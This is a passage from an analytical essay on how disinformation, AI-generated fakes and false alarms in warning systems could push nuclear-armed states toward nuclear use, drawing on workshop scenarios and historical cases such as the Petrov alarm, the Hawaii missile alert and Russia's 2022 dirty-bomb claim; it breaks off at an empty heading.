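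| China, Taiwan and the United States | A rumour spreads that American nuclear weapons are back in Taiwan and that China is preparing a nuclear strike on them. | Chinese missiles in flight carry nuclear warheads | Trusted intermediaries pass on China's message that the missiles are conventional and will land in the sea |

In the Taiwan scenario, a rumour leads people to interpret real military activity as possible nuclear preparation, and the activity makes the rumour more credible. China has blockaded the island, and American and Chinese forces are already fighting when the rumour spreads from Hong Kong. American open-source analysts tell Strategic Command that the rumour may have some basis, because there is evidence of fire orders and of missile launchers dispersing into tunnels. But China uses the same communications system for nuclear and conventional missiles, so the analysts cannot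 tell which kind it is preparing. A satellite then detects two missiles, apparently heading for Okinawa and Guam. Radar could confirm them within minutes, but the president has already begun to select nuclear options.

In this scenario, the CIA also notices that nobody in China has posted about the launches, although the missiles should have taken off over millions of people with smartphones. The satellite may have mistaken another source of heat for missiles, or censors may have removed the posts. Social media provides a useful clue that a government would otherwise miss, but a government that relied on it could misread the silence.

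Every group's solution included high-level contact between people who trust each other. Many of the other ideas would work only if governments had days to act. A fact-finding mission cannot report in the ten minutes after an alarm, and the workshop report concludes that slowing down malicious accounts would probably be "too little, too late" given how fast nuclear decisions are made. The international sensor body could be fast enough if it already existed, but leaders would have to trust its data when their own officers disagreed.

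### Provocation by a third party

Islamic State's role in the NATO scenario is an example of catalytic nuclear war, in which a third party provokes a war between two nuclear powers. According to Johnson, the main fear during the Cold War was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. That never happened, and many analysts considered catalytic war unlikely because terrorists would struggle to obtain a nuclear weapon.

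Johnson thinks the idea that a third party could provoke a nuclear war between other states is worth reconsidering, because the third party may no longer need a weapon. It could interfere with warning systems or distort the information that reaches leaders in a crisis. Johnson opens with an example from 2016, when a fabricated news story led Pakistan's defence minister to remind Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too.

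A catalytic war requires each government to believe that the other did or said something that was really the work of a third party. Direct communication is therefore more useful than it is against most disinformation, since both governments would benefit from exposing the fraud, though they may not realise that they share this interest. An innocent government's denial sounds just like a guilty one's, so the innocent government needs to offer evidence that the other side can test, such as access to a site or advance notice of what its forces will do next.

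Even correctly identifying the attackers might not end the crisis. In the workshop's scenario for India and Pakistan, the militants say insiders in Pakistan's air force helped them steal the warheads. India could establish that militants carried out the attacks and still believe that Pakistan's government had supported them.

Another problem with the theory is that most third-party governments would have little motive to start a nuclear war between major powers, since they know it would probably harm them too. The remaining candidates are groups that would welcome the destruction and actors who want only a limited crisis but misjudge how far it will go. The second possibility seems more likely, because creating tension between two rivals is a common aim and a forger may be unable to stop the reaction once it begins.

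### Rash decisions based on accurate information

Some routes don't require a false report. Slovic and Lin (2020) argue in *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* that ordinary features of human thinking make leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons, and that social media strengthens these features. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Lin wrote the three scenarios.

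Slovic and Lin start by distinguishing fast thinking, which relies on intuition, from slow thinking, which relies on careful analysis. People use fast thinking most of the time, and it serves them well in familiar situations, but it copes badly with large numbers. If every life had equal value, the value of protecting lives would rise in proportion to the number at risk. Instead, people's concern rises steeply for the first life, then flattens as the number grows, and sometimes even falls. Slovic and Lin call the flattening "psychic numbing". If concern grew with the square root of the number of deaths, for example, two million deaths would feel only about four and a half times as bad as 100,000, although the number is twenty times as high.

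People also have limited attention, so when two values conflict, they tend to concentrate on the one that is easier to defend instead of weighing both. For a leader in a crisis, this is usually national security. Slovic and Lin connect this "prominence effect" with political scientist Michael Mazarr's work on imperatives, which are calls to action that feel so obviously right that people don't compare alternatives. One of their examples is the belief, before the Vietnam War escalated, that the United States had to stop communism in Southeast Asia.

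Slovic and Lin think social media is an ideal medium for imperatives. Posts are short and often consist of images or video, and people see them many times a day, so they are likely to process them with fast thinking. Heads of state use the same platforms and are just as susceptible. The route to nuclear use would then be as follows:

1. A stream of alarming posts convinces a leader that the country must act at once.
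2. The leader concentrates on the threat and does not seriously consider other options.
3. The expected deaths remain an abstract number.
4. The leader orders a strike that slower thinking would have ruled out.

The mistaken belief comes at the second step, where the leader concludes there is no acceptable alternative. Someone present could challenge that conclusion. Slovic and Lin recall that John F. Kennedy asked his brother Robert to act as devil's advocate in the Cuban missile crisis, and they suggest having an adviser to present the likely human consequences. They also propose requiring a second official to agree to a launch. They regard time pressure as the greatest obstacle to good judgement and attribute it mainly to the option of launch under attack.

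Social media could affect people lower in the chain of command differently from leaders. Slovic and Lin quote Russell Dougherty, a former head of the Strategic Air Command, who thought it might be critical to keep any debate about using nuclear weapons from launch crews. Crews with smartphones could easily learn of such a debate, and some might then fail to carry out an order. The same technology might make a leader quicker to order a strike and crews less likely to obey. Slovic and Lin call the overall effect on the chain of command unclear. They add that an adversary hoping for disobedience would have a reason to spread doubt among the crews, and that uncertainty about whether crews would obey could weaken deterrence.

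In their October 2026 article, Slovic and Lin apply the argument to AI and support it with a survey experiment. Nearly 3,000 American adults considered a scenario in which the United States could win a ground war with Iran, but a nuclear strike on a major city would end the war sooner and prevent any further deaths of American troops. Support for the strike was 31.6% among participants who read that it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% among those who read that it would kill two million. When participants later saw both options side by side, support for the larger strike fell to 5.1%, but total support for a nuclear strike rose to 40% because the smaller strike looked better by comparison.

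The participants had received explicit casualty estimates, so accurate information did not prevent numbing. The comparison also shows that the list of options can influence a decision even if everything in it is true. An adviser or software that added an extreme option to a president's list might make a lesser nuclear strike look moderate.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about a crisis between nuclear powers. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Those who saw only one death toll had no other figure to compare it with, which could explain much of the result without any lack of feeling. Iran also could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear-armed adversary, a leader who thought only about national security would have a strong reason not to strike. The prominence effect could then encourage restraint, unless the leader believed an attack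 was coming anyway.

Slovic and Lin also give an example of how AI could contribute. During a hypothetical military exercise, an AI system correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and an official who is uncertain but worried sees possible preparations for an attack. That inference may be wrong. The official could check it by asking how often launchers move in this way without an attack following. If the alert includes only the movement, the official has to supply that context.

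### What AI adds to older forms of deception

Deception in war is ancient, and Drollette begins with the Trojan Horse. Forged documents, faked photographs and false rumours also predate AI, so the case that AI creates a new danger depends on how it changes deception.

AI's clearest effect is to make deception easier. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lin writes that language models produce enormous volumes of text, and increasingly images and video, and that using them takes far less expertise than earlier methods did. More people can therefore attempt deception that once required a skilled team. This matters most for catalytic war, which few actors could previously have tried to provoke.

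A large volume of fakes can do harm even if nobody believes them. In passages reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment*, Lin argues that analysts will face a flood of plausible false leads that they must treat as potentially meaningful. Suppose a team can check 200 reports a day and 10,000 arrive. If the team chooses at random, a vital genuine report has a 2% chance of being checked. Filters can improve on a random choice, but a forger who knows roughly what they look for can imitate it.

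A forger who makes many attempts is also more likely to succeed at least once. If each fake had a one in 1,000 chance of misleading an important official, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 fakes would succeed would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts would not be independent. Officials who had seen a hundred fakes would be more suspicious of the next one, so the true figure would probably be lower.

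Very few people take part in nuclear decisions, so tailoring false information to them may matter more than producing a lot of it. One message that fits what a particular adviser already fears could have more influence than a million generic posts. Lawrence Freedman saw disinformation's need for an established narrative as a protection. Tailoring weakens that protection because language models can fit a false claim to a story that the target already believes.

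AI also lets a forger respond to events within minutes. A fake can appear while officials are still trying to find out what happened, and it may be the first detailed account they see. Checking it still takes time, because somebody has to find the original source or contact a witness. That delay matters little when leaders have several days to decide, but a correction that takes half an hour comes too late for a launch decision.

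AI can produce false information even when nobody intends to deceive. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an AI-generated report about a Chinese ship that prompted American military preparations. An official watching only for enemy disinformation might have trusted that report because it came from their own side.

AI's contribution is easy to exaggerate. The story that misled Pakistan's defence minister was an ordinary text article. A better forgery makes little difference to people who would have believed a crude one, but it matters more for trained analysts, who would have rejected a crude one.

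### Genuine messages that people dismiss as fake

As fakes become more common, people also have more reason to doubt authentic material. The Special Operations leader quoted in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) links AI-enabled deception to a higher chance of a large war. One participant in the 2018 workshop called the general problem "the weaponization of uncertainty", because people may be unable to tell whether a claim is true even if nobody convinces them of a particular lie.

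Dismissing a genuine report of an attack would be serious but less dangerous than launching in response to a fake one, because a country with submarines at sea could still retaliate after impact. Dismissing a genuine reassurance could be worse. If a missile test goes off course, for example, the president of the country that launched it might appear on video to explain the accident. If the other side suspects that the video is a deepfake or is meant to buy time, it loses information that could have ended the crisis. Similarly, a government that dismisses an adversary's real warning as fake may cross a line that the adversary intends to defend.

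Private channels can protect messages between governments if the other side answers. In the workshop's NATO scenario, Vladimir Putin has not answered the hotline during the crisis, and the American president turns to Twitter. Private calls also cannot fully replace public statements, which commit a leader in front of an audience. A leader who promises restraint privately can break that promise with less political damage.

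### How much scenarios can establish

A good scenario shows that a route is coherent, meaning that each step is possible and could follow from the one before. It can also reveal missing checks. The Taiwan scenario highlights the danger of using one communications system for both nuclear and conventional missiles, which would exist even if no rumour spread.

A scenario cannot show how likely a route is. The probability of the whole sequence is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of each later step, given that all the earlier ones have happened. A five-step route would have about a 3% chance of being completed if each of these probabilities were 50%, and a 1 in 100,000 chance if each were 10%. The same scenario is consistent with either set of numbers, and no one has measured the actual probabilities for a nuclear crisis.

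Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable. The workshop's Korean scenario includes a heatwave that has killed more than 100 million people, the shutdown of Twitter, a secret North Korean arsenal and an airliner shot down by mistake. The chance of all this happening together is tiny, but that is a poor reason to dismiss the danger, because the scenario's false evacuation order could do similar damage in a more ordinary crisis. The total risk from false information combines the risks from every route, including those nobody has thought of.

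The risk from false information also depends on what would have happened without it. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* considers a route in which AI leaves leaders less well informed, and they launch weapons that they would not have launched with full information. A leader who would have launched anyway does not add to this risk. The analysis lists questions that researchers would need to answer to estimate the size of each effect, and sometimes argues that a route's proponents overrate it. False information could also prevent a war, for example if it led a government to overestimate an adversary's strength. Scenario writers have little reason to explore such cases, so collections of scenarios will tend to overstate the danger of false information.

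Drollette responds to readers who find Lin's scenarios implausible by citing Russia's false claim in October 2022 that Ukraine was preparing a dirty bomb. The episode is good evidence that a nuclear-armed state will use disinformation in a crisis, but it provides much less evidence about the final steps to nuclear use, because no nuclear strike followed.

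## The record of false alarms in warning systems

Warning systems have raised many false alarms, and declassified records describe some of them minute by minute. Because nobody can measure how often the checks on a nuclear launch decision would fail, these alarms are the best available test of the premise that warning data is verified.

Alarms were routine during the Cold War. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, written for the Senate Armed Services Committee, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted how often American officers conferred about what their data meant. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine "missile display conferences", mostly about heat sources and other harmless events. They held another 147, about two a week, on detections that might have threatened North America.

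Four alerts led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior officers and starts measures to protect the forces. One followed the launch of real Soviet missiles in a training exercise, and the other three followed errors. In October 1979, for example, a radar mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile from a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how the news reached William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser. Odom said it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The highest level, a "missile attack conference" that includes the president, had never met.

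### Correct sensors and false displays

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a mass Soviet missile attack that no sensor had detected. A simulated attack from a computer test had entered the live warning display. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained the incident to President Carter in a memo filed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown wrote that the operations staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. But the warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars showed none of the 200 or more submarine missiles on the display. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, received some sensor data directly. They noticed the contradiction within a minute, and a threat assessment conference rejected the alarm in less than six minutes.

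Ten fighters had taken off by the end of the incident, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The president's airborne command post had also taken off, without him on board. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that crews in the underground launch centres for land-based missiles received a preliminary warning. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

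Accounts differ on how quickly NORAD itself recognised the error. Its officers later told Hart that almost from the start they had thought the alarm was very probably false. But in a 2020 collection of documents, the National Security Archive reports that the screens showed 1,400 missiles and that after eight minutes NORAD concluded an "attack was underway". Brown's figure of six minutes is therefore uncertain, especially as the memo was meant to reassure the president. Engineers never managed to reproduce the fault. NORAD had earlier requested money for a separate test computer but had not received it.

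In June 1980, a chip that cost less than 50 cents caused two more alarms. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the events of 3 June from official accounts that disagree on some details.

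| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 02:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
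| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The duty officer moves up to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 02:57–02:58 | The conference ends, and then SAC's alert |

Officers told the Senate investigators that every command post had recognised the error within minutes because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and each post was seeing something different. At one point a screen showed that 220 missiles had already landed.

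Hart and Goldwater concluded that people had corrected the machine's error and that the country had not been close to nuclear war. Podvig is more critical, because the alarm continued for half an hour after NORAD had reported that the sensors were clear, and officers raised it a level when they already believed it was false. The senators explained that the duty officer wanted to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous and blames checklists that assumed the Soviet Union might attack at any minute and had no entry for an officer who did not trust the display.

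The alarm of 6 June supports Podvig's reading. NORAD had returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to try to reproduce the error. When the error recurred, SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, and it kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the Pentagon had closed its conference. At the time, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. NORAD later changed the format of its test message, and SAC told the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's display with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

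One false alarm apparently came close to reaching President Carter. In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, wrote that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at three in the morning by his military assistant, William Odom, who reported 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had seen no launches. The Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, but the hour and the numbers fit 3 June 1980 at least as well.

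In 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction. An official could say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had already written to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

### A false detection

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was a sensor failure. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, identify sunlight as the likely cause. A satellite was watching the missile fields in Montana at a shallow angle, which its designers had chosen to reduce background light. Near the equinox, the sun lined up with the satellite and the missile fields, and high clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite. As more clouds did so, the system reported one launch and then four more.

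Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of validating the warnings, had perhaps eight to fifteen minutes to check them. Chatham House describes what he tried. Readings from other satellites in the same system agreed with the alarm, and bad weather prevented visual confirmation. The computer gave its warning the highest reliability rating, which made Petrov more suspicious, because he thought the system could not achieve that rating in those conditions. Radar had not confirmed an attack either, but that meant little so early, because Soviet radars could detect missiles only in roughly the last fifteen minutes of flight.

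Petrov had no independent sensor to settle the question in time. He doubted that a real attack would be so small and come from a single base, and he distrusted the warning system because its makers had rushed it into service. He reported a false alarm, although he later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He had spent several weeks debugging the system's main computer. He was on duty only because a colleague was ill, and another officer might have trusted the computer more.

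How much depended on Petrov is disputed. He recalled the General Staff calling him for information, so it may have received the warnings automatically. Chatham House thinks a different report from him could have led to a preliminary command, preparing the system to carry out a launch order. A launch was much less likely. Podvig told Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) that standard Soviet and Russian procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on the country's own territory.

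Petrov's superiors investigated him, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for the system's flaws. The Soviet Union apparently responded to the technical problem the next year by adding a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a very different angle.

### A real rocket that looked like a missile

On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar correctly detected a large rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It was a Black Brant XII, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. On radar it resembled an American submarine-launched Trident missile. Russian planners had considered that an attack might begin with a single high-altitude nuclear explosion to blind their radars, so even one missile could plausibly be the start of an attack.

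On 21 December, Norway's foreign ministry had sent neighbouring states a letter that would have identified the rocket. It gave the launch site, the expected impact areas and a range of dates. According to the accounts that Chatham House collects, the letter either went missing or got no further than the Russian foreign ministry, and the radar operators never saw it. They resolved the alarm by continuing to track the rocket, which was heading away from Russia. Most accounts say this took minutes.

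It is still unclear whether the alarm reached Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president. He said publicly that it had led him to use his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and that he and his generals had tracked the rocket's flight. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". But Podvig told Russia Matters that the alarm was unlikely to have reached Yeltsin and rated its seriousness at three out of ten. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the following day. Yeltsin had a motive, because the war in Chechnya had made the army look weak. The most famous detail of the incident may therefore have been staged for political effect, and writers on nuclear risk have repeated it for decades as evidence of how close the world came to war.

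### RYAN and Able Archer

The Soviet Union also had a slower warning system that did not rely on missile sensors. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, set up an intelligence programme called RYAN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Its officers looked for social, economic and political signs that the West was preparing a first strike. Chatham House describes a vicious circle in which officers sent home inflated reports, which increased Moscow's demand for more.

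This can mislead even a careful analyst. Suppose thirty ambiguous reports arrive, and each seems 1.2 times as likely to arrive if an attack is in preparation as if it is not. An analyst who treats the reports as independent would multiply the odds of an attack by 1.2³⁰, or about 240. But if officers sent all thirty because headquarters had asked for such reports, the reports would have arrived whether or not an attack was in preparation, and the odds should barely change.

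The programme reportedly also had a computer model. Business Insider quotes a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews American intelligence for the president. The board found that Soviet leaders had been "highly dependent on a computer model" during the war scare, and that the model used more than 40,000 weighted elements to help assess the balance of power with the United States. Such a model can produce a precise score from doubtful reports without showing how doubtful they were.

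RYAN is central to accounts of Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held on 7–11 November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm. NATO staff rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war. They used new message formats and long radio silences, and reported imaginary nuclear strikes on open frequencies. On 8 or 9 November, Soviet intelligence told its stations in Western Europe that NATO forces were on high alert and asked them to report signs of a first strike. According to Chatham House, the Soviet Union also readied air units in Eastern Europe, moved nuclear missiles to their launch sites and sent submarines under the Arctic ice.

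Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed unusual Soviet activity and advised against raising American readiness in response. He did not know the full extent of the activity, because intercepted communications had not reached the people who needed them. He later wrote that had he known, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given." More accurate information might therefore have made the crisis worse.

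Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders feared an attack. The advisory board, in a passage published by the National Security Archive, had "little doubt" that the Soviets were "genuinely worried". It thought at least some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO strike. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) uses archives from former Warsaw Pact countries to reject this account. Miles finds that the Soviet side watched the exercise calmly and that RYAN was "nowhere near operational". If RYAN was not operational, Soviet leaders can hardly have depended on it.

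The board inferred fear largely from what Soviet forces did, but a government may ready some aircraft during an enemy exercise as a precaution. Miles has better evidence of what Warsaw Pact observers reported, though calm reports do not rule out alarm in the Kremlin. Soviet leaders' memoirs hardly mention Able Archer, which supports Miles's view. There is reasonably good evidence of an unusual Soviet alert, but only poor evidence that anyone was close to ordering a strike. Able Archer is therefore a weak precedent for the claim that false indicators can bring a state to the edge of nuclear war.

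### Cross-checks and context

In each of the four missile alarms, someone checked the warning against other information and correctly judged it false. The sensors themselves provided the check in 1979, 1980 and 1995. In 1983, Petrov's other satellites agreed with the first one, so they did not help him identify the error. The four cases support the argument that a false report alone will not cause a launch, provided that the check uses a source the error has not affected.

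People also asked whether the warning looked like a real attack. This check worked in 1980 and 1983 because the errors were crude. In 1980 a faulty chip produced random numbers, and in 1983 sunlight reflected off clouds appeared as five missiles. If it had appeared as five hundred, Petrov's reasoning would have suggested a real attack. The 1979 alarm was harder to recognise as false because people had written the test scenario to resemble a Soviet attack, as a forger would. This check is therefore likely to work better against accidents than against deliberate deception.

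Expectations can also lead people to misread evidence. On 1 September 1983, Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people aboard. Controllers had been tracking an American reconnaissance plane nearby and confused the two on radar. When the fighter pilot reported flashing lights, the controllers did not reconsider, because they were expecting a spy plane. Fabricated reports could create a similar expectation.

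Tension does not always have this effect. Petrov doubted his alarm even though it came less than four weeks after the Soviets shot down the airliner, when many Soviet officials thought an American attack was possible. But none of the four missile alarms occurred during a direct military confrontation between the superpowers. Scott Sagan, a political scientist cited by the National Security Archive, argues that the 1979 and 1980 alarms could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

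### What a record without a launch can prove

Four safe outcomes are weak statistical evidence. If each alarm of this kind had a 10% chance of leading to a launch, four in a row would still end safely about two times in three. Even at 50%, all four would end safely about 6% of the time. Survivorship also biases the record, because if one of these alarms had led to an all-out nuclear war, there might be no historians to record it. People who look back will therefore tend to find that past alarms ended safely, whatever the odds were.

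The archives are incomplete too. NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own computers before June 1980, although its officers thought they occurred two or three times a year. The public did not learn of a brief alarm on 28 May 1980, caused by the same chip, until a memo from Brown to Carter was released decades later. Russian records are much less complete, and accounts of the 1983 alarm rely heavily on interviews with Petrov.

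The level each alarm reached is more informative than the fact that no war followed. By October 1980, no American alarm had led to a missile attack conference, despite well over a hundred possible threats in the previous two years. This suggests that the lower levels reliably filtered out errors in peacetime. Brzezinski's phone calls suggest a smaller margin of safety, since before the final call came he had already decided that the United States should retaliate.

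## False public information in crises between nuclear-armed states

A false public report is much harder to trace than a sensor alarm, which investigators can follow minute by minute in the logs that warning staff keep. Millions of people may see the report without believing it, and even a minister who believes it may not act. Researchers can therefore infer little about what officials believed from what the public believed, and they can't tell from either whether a state changed its nuclear posture (the readiness, alert level or location of its nuclear weapons).

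In the best-documented cases, there is no public evidence that false content changed nuclear posture. But in 2016, before deepfakes were common, a fake news story led a defence minister to make a veiled nuclear threat.

### Pakistan's reminder to Israel, December 2016

On 20 December 2016, a website called AWDnews published an invented Israeli threat. Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) reports that the headline quoted Israel's defence minister as saying that if Pakistan sent ground troops into Syria, "we will destroy this country with a nuclear attack". The story attributed the words to Moshe Ya'alon, who no longer held the post.

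Three days later Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, replied on Twitter that Israel "forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". He wrote from his personal account, according to Middle East Eye's *Pakistan threatens Israel with nuclear war after fake news report*. Israel's defence ministry answered on Twitter that nobody had made the statement. Asif later deleted the tweet, as Meyer notes in *Fake News, Real Consequences*.

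Asif apparently believed the story, although anyone in his ministry could have found out within a minute that it named the wrong man. Sensors could not have checked the story, because it was about a threat, not a launch. None of these accounts mentions any movement of Pakistani or Israeli nuclear forces. Asif could tweet on his own, but Pakistan's arsenal is under the National Command Authority, a body of senior civilians and military officers. The two countries also weren't in a military confrontation at the time. Meyer thinks a similar mistake during a nuclear standoff could be disastrous.

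Israel could easily refute the story because it concerned a public statement, but stories about the weapons themselves are harder to refute. In August 2016, news outlets around the world reported that the United States had moved its nuclear bombs from Turkey to Romania. The story first appeared on Euractiv, a Brussels news site, and the Russian state news agency Sputnik repeated it in several articles. It was false, but experts had been asking whether the bombs were safe in Turkey after that summer's attempted coup. Meyer points out that official secrecy often prevents governments from confirming or denying such stories, as it did in this case.

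### Korea and the Hawaii missile alert, 2017–18

The organisers of the 2018 workshop on social media and early warning counted six incidents in the Asia-Pacific region between August 2017 and January 2018 in which social media played a part in a possible nuclear conflict. According to Technology for Global Security, three of them, in September, November and December 2017, concerned signs that the United States might be about to attack North Korea. In the other three, in August 2017 and January 2018, social media amplified false alarms of an imminent attack.

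In the September incident, a fake message ordered American civilians to leave South Korea. A government that planned to start a war would probably move its civilians out first, so an analyst in Pyongyang could reasonably have taken a real order as a sign that war was coming. US Forces Korea quickly denied the message, and the rumour faded. North Korea could also have checked whether families were actually leaving. It is not known how its leaders interpreted the message.

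The most serious of the six incidents began on the morning of 13 January 2018, when phones and televisions across Hawaii carried an official alert about an incoming ballistic missile, which ended "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". There was no missile, and the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) announced the same day that nobody had hacked its system and blamed human error.

David Ige, Hawaii's governor, at first said that an employee had "pushed the wrong button" (Fortune 2018). Investigators at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks, instead traced the alert to a drill, as McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*. The state's emergency management agency ran the drill during a change of shift, using a recorded message. The recording contained the words "EXERCISE EXERCISE EXERCISE", but also the text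 of a live alert, including the statement that this was not a drill. The night supervisor had mentioned the drill to the day supervisor only minutes before, but the day supervisor thought the night shift would run it and was not in the room.

One officer on the day shift later wrote that he had believed the attack was real. As his training required, he chose the live alert from a menu, then clicked "yes" at a prompt to confirm. The prompt can stop someone who has pressed the wrong button, but he meant to send the alert. Everyone else on duty knew it was a drill, so a second officer could have stopped him, but the agency's procedures let one person send the alert.

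KPBS's *Hawaii missile drill stated this is not a drill* (2018) and Jalopnik's *The Person Who Sent That Hawaii False Alarm* report when people learned that the Hawaii missile alert was false.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The agency sends the alert |
| 8:09 | The agency tells the governor that it is false |
| 8:10 | The agency tells US Pacific Command and the Honolulu police that there has been no launch |
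| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Twitter and Facebook |
| 8:24 | The governor retweets it, after a delay he blamed on not knowing his Twitter password |
| 8:45 | The agency sends a correction to phones and televisions |

The military knew after three minutes that the alert was false, but most of the public waited 38 minutes to find out, longer than a missile takes to fly from Russia to the United States. The agency's checklist had no step for withdrawing a false alert. McGinnis described widespread panic. These accounts mention no change in the readiness of American nuclear forces.

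The alert was authentic in every technical respect, so the common advice to guard against disinformation by trusting official sources would have failed. Phone companies and most broadcasters passed it on within seconds, as the system requires, and had no discretion to question it.

The greatest nuclear danger may have been that North Korea would misread the alert. American commanders could check it against their own sensors, but North Korea had no satellites or long-range radars. A North Korean official who read the alert could have concluded that the Americans believed they were under attack and would retaliate within minutes. There is no evidence that anyone in Pyongyang drew that conclusion.

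### Russia's "dirty bomb" claim, October 2022

In October 2022, the Russian government openly spread a false story about a Ukrainian dirty bomb. CSIS's *Six Days in October* follows the crisis day by day. On 23 October, Russian state media reported that Ukraine had almost finished a dirty bomb and would blame Russia for the explosion. Sergei Shoigu, Russia's defence minister, made the same claim in calls to his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts. The next day, the chief of the general staff called his counterparts in Washington and London, and a Russian general announced that troops were preparing to operate in a radioactive environment. On 26 October, Vladimir Putin repeated the accusation and oversaw Russia's annual nuclear exercise, which simulated a "massive" nuclear strike. The warnings stopped abruptly after 28 October.

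Russia's evidence was poor. Its foreign ministry tweeted a photograph that supposedly showed a control room at an institute in Kharkiv. DW's *Russia's false case for a dirty bomb in Ukraine* traced the picture to a research reactor near St Petersburg, which Putin had opened in 2021. The ministry had put a false caption on a real photograph. Drollette reports the political scientist Polina Sinovets's argument that Putin also used deepfakes, but gives no example.

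The United States, Britain and France called the allegation "transparently false" on the day Shoigu made his calls, but it still worried them. American officials feared that Russia was preparing an excuse to use nuclear weapons. Ukrainian advances threatened to trap about 25,000 Russian troops on the west bank of the Dnipro, and Western intelligence had intercepted Russian officers' conversations about using such weapons. When reporters asked President Biden about the claim on 25 October, he said he could not yet guarantee that it was a "false flag", meaning an attack that Russia would stage and blame on Ukraine.

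This reaction was reasonable, because a lie is still evidence about the person who tells it. Suppose Russia was three times as likely to make the claim if it was preparing a nuclear strike as if it was not. By Bayes' rule, officials who knew the claim was false should still have tripled their estimate of the odds of a strike. Fact-checkers can show that a dirty bomb does not exist, but not why a government says it does.

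CSIS lists five possible explanations: preparation for nuclear use, a veiled threat, a message to Russians at home, an attempt to distract attention, and sincere belief. It considers a veiled threat less likely than preparation or sincere belief, partly because the Russians made no clear demands and American officials saw no unusual movements of Russian nuclear forces. The lack of observed movements is also evidence against preparation for a strike, though weaker evidence if Russia could have prepared a small strike without being detected.

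If the Russians sincerely believed the claim, bad intelligence had misled their leaders, and Western denials would not have convinced them. An American nuclear alert would then have been dangerous because it would have looked like proof of a plot. The United States responded almost entirely with public statements and private diplomacy. It also encouraged India and China to oppose nuclear use, and American officials later said that this helped to deter Putin. Outsiders cannot verify that, since nobody knows whether Putin intended to use nuclear weapons.

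The false claim therefore helped change what Western officials believed, and they urgently planned for a Russian nuclear strike. There is no public evidence that it changed either side's nuclear posture. Russia has since made similar accusations. In February 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Concocts Fresh Ukrainian Bomb Claims* (2026), one of Russia's intelligence services said that France and Britain were considering giving Ukraine nuclear weapons. French, British and Ukrainian officials quickly rejected the accusation.

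### India and Pakistan, May 2025

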